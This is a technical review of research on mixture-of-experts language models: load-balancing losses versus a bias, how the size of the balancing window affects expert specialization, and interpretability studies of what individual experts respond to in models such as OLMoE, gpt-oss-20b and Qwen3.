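Guo and colleagues' method had the best score in 29 of 33 comparisons with four baselines, and they report a largest relative gain over the balancing loss of 23.79%. The gains are large, but the baselines look weak. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the released DeepSeekMoE-16B scored 37.7% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and that its chat version scored 48.5%. After Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the model, it scored 29.3% with the balancing loss and 33.4% with all three losses. The two teams' test settings differ, but the comparison suggests that the new losses may partly have undone damage from the fine-tuning.

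The evidence that the balancing loss causes the overlap is also weaker than the evidence that the new losses reduce it. Guo and colleagues report that fine-tuning with no extra losses gave better scores than fine-tuning with only the balancing loss, but used the experts less evenly. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the busiest expert had 7.1 times the average load without the balancing loss and 3.5 times with it. They also report that the balancing loss alone gave a silhouette coefficient more than 0.05 higher than no extra losses. This coefficient measures how much closer tokens lie to other tokens of the same expert than to those of other experts, so a higher value means cleaner separation. Yet they conclude that the experts were more distinct without the loss, so either the numbers or the conclusion is reversed in the text.

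Harm during fine-tuning has a simpler explanation. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on data that matched the type of test, such as mathematics or code. An expert that learned code during pretraining might have handled an equal share of the whole training mix, but when every batch is mathematics, equal use requires it to take mathematics too. The harm would then come from the narrow batches as much as from the loss.

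Guo and colleagues also try to prove that distinct experts are compatible with equal loads. The proof assumes that the specialties are equally large, because it starts with two non-overlapping sets of points of equal size. Their measurements support the claim better, since adding the new losses barely changed the balance. Hu and colleagues saw the same in pretraining, where the balancing loss settled near its minimum within about 5,000 steps whether or not they added their own losses.

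### Replacing the loss with a bias

If the gradient from the balancing loss interferes with specialization, replacing the loss with a bias should help. The bias slightly improved perplexity in Wang and colleagues' models, which had 1 billion and 3 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion and 300 billion tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* repeats the comparison at larger scale, with a 15.7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.33 trillion tokens and a 228.7-billion-parameter model trained on 578 billion.

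The models with the bias made small but fairly consistent gains, doing better in 17 of 20 comparisons and tying in one. Bits per byte, a measure of prediction error, fell from 0.727 to 0.724 in the smaller model and from 0.656 to 0.652 in the larger. The larger model also solved 74.5% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, up from 70.7%, but its MMLU score fell from 68.3% to 67.2%.

The same report contains the most direct evidence on specialization. DeepSeek's researchers ran two 16-billion-parameter models, one trained with the loss and one with the bias, on three domains from a public collection of text, and plotted each expert's load relative to an equal share. In the model trained with the bias, more experts had a high load on one domain and a low load on another, and this difference appeared in every layer. The researchers judged this from the plots and did not quantify it.

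The two models also differ in the amount of text over which they balance load. The baseline balanced it within each sequence of text, while the bias balanced it over the whole batch. A model trained with a loss that balanced over the batch matched the validation loss of the model with the bias, so the better prediction seems to come from the larger balancing window. The researchers don't report domain patterns for the model with the batch-level loss, so the window could also explain the greater specialization.

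Other teams have not reliably reproduced the performance advantage. Guo and colleagues' average results were better with the bias in one model and with the loss in two, *Slicing and Dicing* found that the bias hurt performance with many experts, and Teng, Li and Wen's models did better with the loss. There is less evidence for the pattern by domain. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) treats as established that both the bias and a loss over the whole batch produce specialized experts, but it cites this claim rather than testing it with a new measurement.

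### What the researchers measured

| Experiment | Model | Balancing compared | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | OLMoE test models | loss at 0.01 or none | prediction, expert use in the first layer |
| Cheng and colleagues | 925 million parameters | loss at 0.001 or none | ten benchmarks |
| *Slicing and Dicing* | up to 1,024 experts | loss at 0.01 or 0.0001, bias or none | performance, load imbalance |
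| Guo and colleagues | three models of about 16 billion parameters, fine-tuned | loss at 0.001, no loss, bias, two added losses | 11 benchmarks, load, overlap between experts |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | 15.7 and 228.7 billion parameters | loss or bias | ten benchmarks, load by domain |

None of these measurements shows whether the concepts that share an expert are related. Guo and colleagues' overlap score comes closest. For each token, it finds the tokens with the most similar internal representations and computes the fraction that went to a different expert. Suppose one expert alone handles all the chemistry tokens and all the French ones. Each token's neighbors come from its own group, so the score for this expert's tokens is zero, the best possible value, even though chemistry and French are unrelated.

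Measuring load by domain has a similar limit. DeepSeek's plots cover only three domains, so an expert used heavily for mathematics and rarely for code would look specialized even if it also processed recipes and sports results.

### Whether balance blocks specialization or makes it possible

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the balancing loss, by forcing the model to use all experts about equally, could keep experts from specializing in domains. They think this might explain why earlier researchers found little specialization. They would also like some experts to run on most or all tokens if that turns out to be useful, but the loss penalizes this.

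*Input Domain Aware MoE* (2025) makes the stronger claim that specialization and balance are fundamentally opposed. It argues that a specialized router should give one expert a very high probability for each token, while the balancing loss penalizes high probabilities. It also argues that tokens near the boundary between two experts may keep switching between them as the two pressures compete.

The argument is incomplete because the loss averages probabilities over a batch, so a router can be decisive about every token and still keep the loads equal, as Xu and colleagues noted. The loss opposes decisive routing only when concepts differ in frequency. Guo and colleagues' account of a feedback loop has the same gap, because a router can satisfy the loss either by treating all experts alike on every token or by decisively choosing different experts for different tokens.

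The argument for the balancing loss is that an expert must receive tokens to learn anything. In the unbalanced OLMoE layer, one or two experts handled every subject in the training text, which is about as far from one concept per expert as a layer can be. This run suggests that dropping the loss doesn't lead a model to give each common concept its own expert, although an unbalanced model with 128 experts could in theory do so for the 127 most common concepts. The synthetic models that found their true groups without a penalty had an easier task, because every expert contributed to every prediction and so kept getting a training signal.

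The final model from Muennighoff and colleagues is also evidence against their suspicion. They trained it with a loss weight of 0.01 and still report that its experts specialize by domain and vocabulary. So the usual loss doesn't prevent specialization, but this result doesn't show how much more the experts would specialize under a weaker one, and the collapsed run can't serve as the comparison.

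When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned already trained experts without the loss, their models kept working and even improved. This suggests that the loss matters early and becomes unnecessary once every expert has learned something useful, so a developer could turn it off partway through training. But Muennighoff and colleagues report that routing in OLMoE settled early in pretraining, so the division of labor might already be fixed by then.

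Equal loads don't guarantee specialization either. In a blog post about models with around 50 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, Li, Jin and colleagues distinguish ordinary collapse from what they call under-specialization, in which each expert gets its fair share of tokens but several respond to similar tokens and contribute little. They propose comparing the experts' importance, the sum of each one's mixing weights, instead of standard measures of load such as token counts, which don't reveal the problem. An expert with a weight of 0.5 on each of 1,000 tokens has ten times the importance of one with a weight of 0.05 on each of another 1,000, although their loads are equal. Shazeer and colleagues had penalized uneven importance in 2017.

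With the AdamW optimizer, Li and colleagues find under-specialization mostly in early layers and excessive concentration mostly in late ones. One diagnostic is the gap between a token's highest router score and the lowest score among its chosen experts. If the gap is small, the router scores all eight chosen experts almost equally, and they are nearly interchangeable.

Hernanz describes an extreme case from another team's model, which had about 60 billion parameters and used the bias for balancing. Under AdamW, the experts in the lowest mixture-of-experts layers received so little training signal that weight decay shrank their weights until switching the experts off barely changed the model. Under Muon, the weights didn't shrink, but switching the experts off still made little difference. The team kept these experts in use by adding a loss early in training that trained the first mixture-of-experts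 layer's output to predict the text directly.

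## Language models balanced over small batches or large ones

DeepSeek's two 16-billion-parameter models differed in their balancing method and in their balancing window, the set of tokens over which the load is counted. The window can be one sequence of a few thousand tokens, the few sequences that one processor handles at a time (a micro-batch), or all the sequences that contribute to one weight update (the global batch), often several hundred or more.

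### Two domains and four experts

Suppose that half of all text is code and half is French. A layer has four experts and runs one per token. Code uses experts 1 and 2 equally, French uses experts 3 and 4 equally, and the router is certain about every token, so $P_i = f_i$. The usual balancing loss, without its weight, then depends on the window:

| Tokens in the window | Load shares of the four experts | $N\sum_i f_i P_i$ |
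|---|---|---|
| code and French equally | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 1 |
| code only | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 2 |
| French only | 0, 0, ½, ½ | 2 |

The routing is the same in all three rows. The loss is already at its uniform-use value of 1 when computed over both domains, but it is twice as high in windows that contain only one domain. If each token is still routed to one expert with certainty, the router can lower the loss to 1 in those windows only by sending a quarter of the code tokens and a quarter of the French tokens to each expert, so that all four experts mix the two domains.

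If a window instead holds $n$ sequences, each drawn at random from one of the two domains, the expected loss is $1 + 1/n$, which is 1.25 for four sequences, 1.03 for 32 and 1.002 for 512. Chen and colleagues, who proposed φ-balancing, make the same point about balancing penalties in general. Because the penalties are curved, their average over small batches differs from the penalty on the average load, and this difference pushes the router to balance every small batch.

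Balancing load over narrow windows could explain why unrelated subjects share experts. If each window contains only one broad family of subjects, exact balance within windows forces every expert to serve every family. Exact balance over the whole training mix requires only a few experts to serve several families, so it can't explain the sharing by itself. The router's suppression of shared directions may add to the mixing.

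### Counting load across processors

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, examined how training software counts load. Large runs divide each batch among $G$ groups of processors. Common frameworks compute the loss separately in each group $g$ and average the results:

$$L_{\text{micro}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i^{(g)} P_i^{(g)}.$$

Each group holds only a few sequences, and developers often fill a micro-batch with text from one domain because this makes the overall mixture easier to control. The one-domain windows in the example therefore occur in practice.

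The remedy is to average the load shares across groups before multiplying. With $\bar f_i$ and $\bar P_i$ as the averages over all groups,

$$L_{\text{global}} = N\sum_i \bar f_i \bar P_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} N\sum_i \bar f_i\, P_i^{(g)}.$$

The right-hand side can be computed with little communication, because each group can keep its own routing probabilities and needs only $\bar f_i$ from the others, which is one number per expert.

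Some runs have too few processors to hold the global batch at once, so they process it in several rounds before each update. For these runs, Qiu and colleagues keep a running total of each expert's tokens and reset it after the update. The window therefore grows with each round until the update.

*GRIN* (2024) had already computed load shares across groups. Its training software didn't spread experts over processors, so uneven local loads caused no dropped tokens. But Qiu and colleagues point out that *GRIN* didn't separately measure the effect of computing the shares this way.

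### What a wider window changed

Qiu and colleagues trained models of three sizes on text that included several languages, mathematics and general knowledge. The smallest had 3.4 billion parameters (0.6 billion active per token) and 64 experts per layer. The others had 15 billion (2.54 billion active) and 43 billion (6.6 billion active), both with 160 experts per layer. All used a balancing loss, ran the top four experts per token and had four shared experts. The table gives each window as a number of 4,096-token sequences. Perplexity is an average over held-out texts from eight domains.

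| Model and training tokens | Window | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion parameters, 120 billion tokens | 4 | 8.167 | 41.63 | 13.57 |
| | 512 | 8.038 | 43.48 | 15.31 |
| 3.4 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | 4 | 7.347 | 48.97 | 21.30 |
| | 512 | 7.198 | 49.84 | 25.40 |
| 15 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | 16 | 5.778 | 59.99 | 48.07 |
| | 512 | 5.603 | 60.78 | 54.28 |
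| 43 billion parameters, 120 billion tokens | 8 | 5.862 | 54.98 | 42.08 |
| | 128, with running total | 5.779 | 57.30 | 46.32 |

Perplexity fell by between 1.4% and 3.0%, compared with about 0.6% when DeepSeek's researchers replaced the loss with a bias in their original experiments. The benchmark scores are noisier than perplexity. In the second pair of runs, a window of 128 scored 28.81 on GSM8K, compared with 25.40 for a window of 512, although its perplexity was slightly worse.

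The size of the window affected perplexity far more than the loss weight did. In the 120-billion-token runs of the smallest model, Qiu and colleagues kept the window at four sequences and cut the loss weight from 0.008 to 0.004 and 0.001. Perplexity fell from 8.167 to 8.154 and 8.159 respectively, at most a tenth of the gain from widening the window.

A weaker balancing loss may have helped so little because, over a narrow window, it still penalized separating domains by more than the separation improved prediction. In the two-domain example, keeping the domains apart adds 1 to the balancing loss before weighting, so at a weight of 0.001 it adds 0.001 per layer, or 0.024 over 24 layers. The wider window improved the small model's prediction loss by only about 0.016. This comparison assumes that separating real domains adds about as much to the balancing loss as in the example.

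The bias in loss-free balancing was even more sensitive to the number of sequences over which load was counted. In the same small model, perplexity was 8.521 with four sequences and 8.080 with 512. A bias computed from one micro-batch applies to the next, which may come from another domain, so counting load over only a few sequences probably makes the bias keep adjusting to the most recent domain.

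Widening the window helps less as the window grows. In the 400-billion-token runs, widening it from 2 to 512 sequences lowered perplexity by 0.185, but the improvement slowed after 128. Running six experts per token instead of four with a narrow window helped less than widening the window from two sequences to eight.

### Diversity, timing and a mixture of both losses

A wider window contains more varied text and more tokens, and the extra tokens make the estimated load shares less noisy. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) attributes the benefit of a wider window to this lower noise. Qiu and colleagues tested the two explanations by computing the loss on a micro-batch's worth of tokens drawn at random from the whole global batch.

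| Tokens used to count load | Perplexity, 120 billion training tokens | Perplexity, 400 billion training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| one micro-batch | 8.167 | 7.383 |
| random tokens, same number | 8.041 | 7.214 |
| global batch | 8.038 | 7.198 |

The random tokens gave over 90% of the benefit in both settings, so the number of tokens matters little. The two explanations are related, though, because tokens from the same document are alike, so 16,000 tokens from four documents give a noisier estimate of overall load than 16,000 from hundreds of documents.

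Qiu and colleagues also changed the window during training. Widening it from 2 sequences to 512 a tenth of the way through gave only about half the benefit of using the wide window throughout, and widening it halfway through gave about a third. This fits the finding that OLMoE's routing settled early. But narrowing the window halfway through lost about 95% of the benefit, so a model can still lose specialized experts after early training, even though it is hard to gain them by then.

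Wide windows leave loads uneven on individual processors. In the 43-billion-parameter model, each training step took 1.64 seconds with the wide window and 1.55 with the narrow one, a slowdown of 5.8%. Communication caused about one percentage point of this, and uneven local loads caused most of the rest. Qiu and colleagues added a micro-batch loss with 1% of the global loss's weight, starting at step 20,000. The slowdown fell to 2.6%. Perplexity rose from 5.779 to 5.795, but about four fifths of the wide window's improvement over the narrow one remained.

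### Domains and finer concepts

Qiu and colleagues measured how often each expert ran on text from different domains. With the narrow window, experts ran about equally often on English literature, and no expert's frequency exceeded 0.15 on mathematics or code. With the wide window, many experts had frequencies above 0.2 on mathematics, more than three times what equal use would give in any of their models (at most 0.0625).

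Related domains also tended to use the same experts. Chinese instruction data, law and literature shared many of their frequently used experts, and these hardly overlapped with the experts for code. This is some evidence that experts group similar material, although they might just be responding to Chinese characters.

With the wide window, the router also gave its chosen experts higher scores in every layer. A router can reduce a narrow-window loss partly by scoring all experts almost equally. In the example, if it gives the two code experts an average probability of 26% each on code and the other two 24% each, it can still send every code token to experts 1 and 2, but the loss in a code-only window falls from 2 to 1.04.

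These results concern broad domains, and the argument about windows applies only to concepts that cluster in particular documents. Code fills some documents and is missing from others, while nouns and commas appear at similar rates in nearly every document. An expert for commas would have about the same load share in one sequence as in the whole training mix, so balancing over a narrow window would penalize it little more than balancing over a wide one. Narrow windows should therefore discourage experts for topics but have little effect on experts for word classes or punctuation. Qiu and colleagues think narrow windows partly explain why most earlier models showed specialization by token but not by domain.

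A wide window also does not solve the problem of unequal frequency, because most finer concepts are still too rare to fill an expert's equal share. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only how often experts run in each domain. They did not test whether algebra and geometry go to different experts, or whether an expert that runs often on mathematics also handles recipes.

### Later tests

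The closest replication found a much smaller effect. In *Function Over Form*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, 0.5 billion of them active, on 100 billion tokens. Each layer had 128 experts and ran eight per token. When they computed the usual balancing loss over a global batch of 512 sequences instead of a micro-batch of 4, perplexity fell from 8.4650 to 8.4604, or 0.05%. Qiu and colleagues had found a 1.6% drop with the same two batch sizes and a similar amount of training. All six benchmark scores in *Function Over Form* improved, by an average of about 0.6 points.

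The difference might come from the data, since a wider window would add less if He and colleagues' micro-batches already mixed several domains. It might also come from the routers, which scored each expert separately with a sigmoid in He and colleagues' models but used softmax in Qiu and colleagues' main comparison. He and colleagues also tested five windows with their own loss, which penalizes experts for processing the same tokens, and perplexity fell steadily from 8.4518 to 8.4433 as the window grew from 4 sequences to 512. It therefore seems reliable that wider windows help, but the size of the benefit isn't.

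The moving average in Chen and colleagues' φ-balancing extends the balancing window across successive batches. Their best settings gave the newest batch 60% to 70% of the weight, so the average covered only about two batches. When they raised the global batch size from 32 to 512, MMLU rose by 0.78 points with the usual loss and by 0.30 with the moving average, which started higher. This is weak evidence about window size, because a larger batch also changes the updates to the rest of the model. Their plots of eight experts across six sources of text show sharper preferences with the moving average, but also somewhat uneven loads, so looser balance may explain part of the difference.

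*EMO* (2026), in which the router chooses a pool of experts for each document, found that balancing load within micro-batches made training unstable and that balancing across micro-batches fixed the instability.

### Windows in recent models

Alibaba's Qwen3 models use the global-batch loss, according to Qiu and colleagues. Microsoft's Sigma-MoE-Tiny, which has 96 experts per layer and runs one per token, uses it too. *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) reports that, despite this loss, the least-used expert in the lowest layer got almost no tokens and the busiest got nearly three times its share. The loss stayed near its minimum because the router had made the mean probabilities $P_i$ uniform, and $N\sum_i f_i P_i$ then equals 1 whatever the load shares $f_i$ are. Microsoft fixed the imbalance by running more experts per token in the lowest eight layers for the first 90% of training.

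Models that balance with a bias usually count load over the whole batch. Kimi's developers combine statistics on router scores from all processors before setting each bias, according to *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026).

Some models still balance over small batches as a second, weaker constraint, as DeepSeek-V3 does. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) adds a micro-batch loss that balances groups of experts. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) computes its balancing loss over each worker's own batch but sums the counts for its bias across workers.

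Developers disagree about how strong the per-sequence loss should be. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) uses a weight of 0.001 alongside a bias. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses 0.0005, which it describes as relatively high and chosen to keep experts balanced on data unlike the pretraining mix. If Qiu and colleagues used their usual weight of 0.008 for the global loss, the micro-batch loss they added had a weight of only 0.00008. Their small model also did no better with a narrow-window loss of 0.001 than with one of 0.004, so weights like these may be large enough to discourage domain experts. But only the loss balanced the load in that test, and nobody has repeated it in a model with a bias.

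## What experts in trained models respond to

Qiu and colleagues' measurements by domain don't show what else each expert handles. Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to list the concepts that share an expert, then check whether those concepts are related.

### Sorting an expert's features by meaning

Lasy and colleagues made such lists for two released models, OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b. They treated each autoencoder latent as one fine-grained concept, with about 33,000 latents per layer for OLMoE and about 131,000 for gpt-oss-20b. The gpt-oss-20b model has 32 experts per layer and runs four per token.

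To link latents to experts, they measured how close each expert comes to running on a token. Expert $i$ runs if its router score $r_i$ beats $\tau_i$, the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. The margin is $m_i = r_i - \tau_i$, and the part of it that comes from latent $f$ is roughly

$$c_{if}(x) = z_f\; d_f \cdot \nabla_x m_i(x),$$

where $z_f$ is how strongly the latent fires, $d_f$ is its direction in the hidden state $x$, and the gradient gives the margin's response to a small change in $x$. If an expert's margin is 0.4 and one latent contributes 0.5, removing that latent would leave a margin of about −0.1, and the expert would not run.

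A latent's score for an expert is its average positive contribution on tokens routed to that expert, minus the same average on all other tokens. Lasy and colleagues assigned each latent to at most one expert, preferring the highest score, and kept the top 20 for each expert. A language model described each latent, and a clustering algorithm grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. The researchers then counted the clusters that each expert's 20 latents fell into.

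This number should be 1 under the Domain Specialisation Hypothesis (one coherent domain per expert) and approach 20 under the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis (a scattered collection). It averaged 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. It would be about 16.6 if the latents fell at random into 50 equal-sized clusters. Lasy and colleagues conclude that experts keep some thematic coherence but mostly combine unrelated concepts. One expert responds to both C preprocessor directives and spices and herbs, and another to both medical conditions and electronic components.

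However, expecting each expert to cover only one cluster is unrealistic for these models. Under equal use, every expert in both models processes an eighth of all tokens. If each token belonged to exactly one of 50 equally common clusters, an expert would need at least seven clusters to fill its share. The actual minimum is lower because tokens have dozens of active latents and so belong to several clusters at once, but a balanced expert could still cover several clusters without being incoherent.

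The count also does not reflect how the latents divide among the clusters. An expert with ten latents in one cluster and one in each of ten others would score 11, the same as an expert with about two latents in each of 11 clusters, even though the first has a clear main theme. Rare latents count as much as common ones, so 11 clusters of latents need not mean that the expert's tokens divide evenly among 11 subjects.

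The comparison with chance may instead overstate how much the experts differ from random, because the figure of 16.6 assumes equal clusters and meaning clusters probably differ in size. If their sizes fell as 1/rank, 20 random latents would occupy only about 12.5 clusters, and the experts would look nearly random. Shuffling the real latents among the experts would give a better baseline.

Lasy and colleagues also ran about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including code, legal text and scientific papers, through gpt-oss-20b. For each expert, they divided a source's share of the expert's tokens by the source's share of all tokens. This ratio can be at most 8 for an expert that processes an eighth of the tokens. If the experts in a layer specialized by source, many ratios would be near 0 and a few would be very high. Most were close to 1 or below it, although some experts had high ratios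 for code or scientific papers. This is good evidence that experts don't divide text by source, but weaker evidence that they don't divide it by subject, since one subject can appear in several sources.

### Why unrelated concepts might share an expert

Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations for mixed experts. One is interference between concepts that share an expert's weights. Concepts that often occur in the same token can disturb each other's computations. Spices and preprocessor directives almost never occur together, so they can share weights with little interference. A router that minimized interference would therefore separate related concepts and group unrelated ones.

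However, related concepts may need similar processing, which would favor sending them to the same expert. For example, one set of weights might be useful for both French and Spanish verbs. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens with similar content or tokens that need similar computation. Chaudhari and colleagues' toy models don't settle the question either, because their features occurred independently, so no two were more closely related than any others.

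The other explanation is that balancing over narrow batches spreads each subject across all experts. OLMoE's batches were not narrow, at 4 million tokens each, but training software can compute the balancing loss over much smaller pieces of a batch. OpenAI has not reported the batch size for gpt-oss-20b.

These explanations make different predictions. Mixing caused by narrow windows should fade as developers widen the window, while mixing caused by interference should remain.

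### How well the latents predict routing

The lists of latents are useful only if they track the router's choices. Lasy and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each expert to predict from the active latents whether the expert would run. They compared these with classifiers that used other information and scored all of them by F1, which combines precision (the fraction of predicted cases that are right) with recall (the fraction of real cases that the classifier finds). A perfect F1 score is 1.

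| Information used | OLMoE, layer 11 | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| The current token | 0.564 | 0.296 |
| The current and previous tokens | 0.633 | 0.356 |
| The largest entries of the hidden state | 0.666 | 0.586 |
| The largest principal components | 0.680 | 0.536 |
| The active latents | 0.740 | 0.730 |

The current token alone explains a good part of the routing in OLMoE but much less in gpt-oss-20b. The latents did best in both layers shown, but not in every layer. In layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b, where the autoencoder reconstructs the hidden state least accurately, they scored 0.439, compared with 0.559 for the largest entries of the hidden state. This weakness also affects the cluster counts, because a poor autoencoder may omit concepts that matter to the router.

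Prediction also improved as the classifier used more latents per token, from 0.280 with one to 0.789 with 128 in layer 20. Lasy and colleagues take this as evidence for mixed experts, but it is weak evidence. A chemistry expert could also need many latents, because no single latent would fire on every chemistry token.

The RouterInterp method turns the latents into a written description of each expert. A language model reads passages in which one of the expert's top 45 latents fires and the expert runs, along with passages in which the same latent fires but the expert doesn't run. It then writes a single description of when the expert runs. For one expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the description lists bruises and other injuries, code and scientific notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic parts such as diodes.

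Another language model used these descriptions to judge 100 passages per expert, 15 of which contained tokens routed to that expert. The mean F1 was 0.60 for OLMoE and 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.34 and 0.30 for a list of each expert's 100 most frequent tokens. In a small check on 150 passages, the judging model agreed with human raters about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

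The scores rose as the descriptions covered more latents, up to the maximum of 45. A long list of unrelated triggers can therefore score better than a short one, so a high score doesn't show that an expert responds to a single concept.

### Short labels that fit most experts

Herbst and colleagues labeled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three layers of Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B and three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They found that labels of 3 to 12 words fit most of these experts.

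They measured how active an expert was on a token by the size of its contribution to the hidden state, $g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$, where $g_i$ is the mixing weight. They chose this measure because an expert can run on a token and still add almost nothing. From about 62,500 passages of 32 tokens, they kept the 40 where the expert's contribution to any single token was largest. A language model read 20 of these and wrote a label for the expert. A judging model then used the label on ten of the remaining passages and on ten passages where other experts in the same layer contributed strongly.

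Most experts scored above 0.8, and experts in Qwen3 often scored above 0.9. The labels include chemical and biological suffixes, patent and court citations, and the rules of role-playing games. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, and are neither broad domain specialists nor simple word detectors.

To test this conclusion without labels, they sorted the vocabulary into groups of similar words, from 10 broad groups to 5,000 narrow ones. They compared each expert's mix of groups with the average for its layer, on a scale from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no overlap). They did this for both the tokens the expert received and the tokens its output made more likely.

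| Expert in OLMoE | Label F1 | Received, 10 groups | Received, 5,000 groups | Promoted, 10 groups | Promoted, 5,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets, layer 15 | 1.00 | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games, layer 14 | 0.82 | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Asian and African names, layer 9 | 0.88 | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The LaTeX expert receives almost the same mix of tokens as the rest of its layer, but it promotes a narrow set. Its label describes what it does when it contributes most, but gives little information about the many other tokens the router sends it.

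Herbst and colleagues interpret the higher scores with 5,000 groups as a sign that the experts have narrow tasks. Part of that rise is automatic, because dividing broad groups into narrower ones can't make two mixes look more alike. The low scores with ten groups are more informative. An expert that promoted words from only one of ten equally common groups would score about 0.76, so the experts in the table are far from specializing in a single broad group.

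They also tested whether the labels predict what an expert does in new text. For each of 30 random experts in OLMoE, they had a language model write 20 sentences from the expert's label, each with a word that should activate the expert and a word that the expert should promote. For example, if the label covered fixed phrases, "the" in "the elephant in the room" should activate the expert, and the expert should promote "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the word it should promote. On sentences written for other experts, it did not run in 80% of cases.

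That 80% is weak evidence, because OLMoE runs 8 of 64 experts per token, so a random expert would fail to run on 87.5% of tokens. The experts also consistently ran on sentences written from their labels, which is better evidence that each label describes a real trigger of its expert. But sentences written from a label can't reveal the expert's other triggers. Lasy and colleagues make the same objection to several 2026 studies that link experts to code, particular languages or refusals of unsafe requests. Those studies show that an expert takes part in a behavior, but not that it does nothing else.

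### How both results can hold for OLMoE

The two tests ask different questions about the same experts.

| | Herbst and colleagues | Lasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the expert | 3 to 12 words | a paragraph, as long as the distinct triggers require |
| Passages where the expert ran | 10 of its 40 strongest | 15, at any strength |
| Passages for comparison | 10 strong ones from other experts | 85 in which the expert never ran |
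| F1 from always answering "yes" | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Result for OLMoE | mostly above 0.8 | 0.60 on average |

Much of the difference in scores comes from the ratio of positive to negative passages. A label that fits 80% of the expert's passages and wrongly fits 20% of the others has an F1 of 0.80 when tested on ten of each. On 15 positive and 85 negative passages, the same label scores 0.55, because it produces 17 false positives and only 12 true positives. A score of 0.8 in one test and 0.55 in the other could therefore describe equally good labels.

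The passages an expert contributes most to also differ from the rest of the passages it runs on. For example, an expert might contribute most to LaTeX but also run on recipes, brand names and legal phrases, where it contributes little. If a test uses ten of its strongest passages, eight of them are LaTeX, and the label "LaTeX" produces no false positives, the label scores 0.89. If the test instead uses passages of any strength, LaTeX might account for a fifth of them, and the same label would score at most 0.33.

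Lasy and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In their test, Herbst and colleagues' labeling method averaged 0.305 on OLMoE, barely above the score for always answering "yes". The labels of 19% of OLMoE's experts were so narrow that they scored zero. The tests also differ in how strictly the judging model must match a passage to a label, so some of the drop comes from a harsher judge.

The short labels are still evidence of some coherence. If an expert's strongest passages divided evenly among 11 unrelated triggers, a label naming one of them would fit about one passage in 11 and score about 0.17. Most experts scored above 0.8, so their strongest passages usually have a theme that a few words can describe. A typical OLMoE expert probably has a main theme where it contributes most and a miscellaneous set of triggers elsewhere. Neither team measured how an expert's total contribution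 divides between the two.

Herbst and colleagues found that a short label can miss some of an expert's triggers. One expert in layer 11 of OLMoE was labeled as completing common abbreviations because 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e.". The expert also completed the beginnings of ordinary words, file paths and web addresses. The label matched no passages from other experts, but it matched only three of this expert's ten. Herbst and colleagues attribute the failure to the labeling model focusing on the most frequent pattern, and they don't claim that experts respond only to a single concept.

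### Separate neurons inside a mixed expert

A mixed expert might still process its concepts separately. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* tests this by examining neurons, the internal units of an expert. The six models it covers have between 512 and 1,536 neurons per expert. For each type of text, it scores a neuron by the total size of its contribution to the hidden state, including the expert's mixing weight. The nine types are free text and multiple-choice questions for each of chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, plus free text for code.

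For each type of text, the researchers selected the highest-scoring 6.25% of neurons in a layer, then repeated the selection on new documents of the same type. Between 58% and 74% of the neurons recurred, depending on the model. Two different types shared only 15% to 24%, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance. The agreement within a type was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than expected from the number of selected neurons in each expert. So both the experts and particular neurons inside them recur for a given type of text.

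The same study defines an expert as enriched for a type of text if the expert holds an unusually large share of the neurons selected for that type alone. In OLMoE, 17% of experts on average are enriched for a given type, and they hold 72% of its exclusive neurons. On new documents, these experts' share of routing was 13.5 percentage points larger for that type than for other types. The difference ranged from 3.7 points in Qwen1.5-MoE to 26 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

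Based on these figures, the average expert is enriched for 1.2 to 2.1 of the nine types, depending on the model. Enriched experts still process other types, so an expert can look specialized when researchers measure its enrichment and mixed when they list everything it processes.

The types of text reflect format as well as subject. For the same category, the neurons overlapped by about 35% between the two formats, compared with more than 60% between two samples in the same format. Some of an expert's apparent domain may be a response to multiple-choice questions.

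If unrelated concepts used separate neurons, they could share an expert with little interference, as the interference explanation requires. Herbst and colleagues found related evidence by training classifiers to detect each of 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of code, from one or a few neurons. Classifiers that used a single neuron did much better with neurons from experts than with neurons from ordinary models.

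Their comparison favors the experts in two ways. They tested only tokens that the router had sent to the expert, so the router may already have done some of the sorting. They also picked the best result for each concept from every expert in every layer, which gives OLMoE 1,024 candidates and an ordinary model with 16 layers only 16. The gap is large enough that some of it is probably real, but how much is uncertain.

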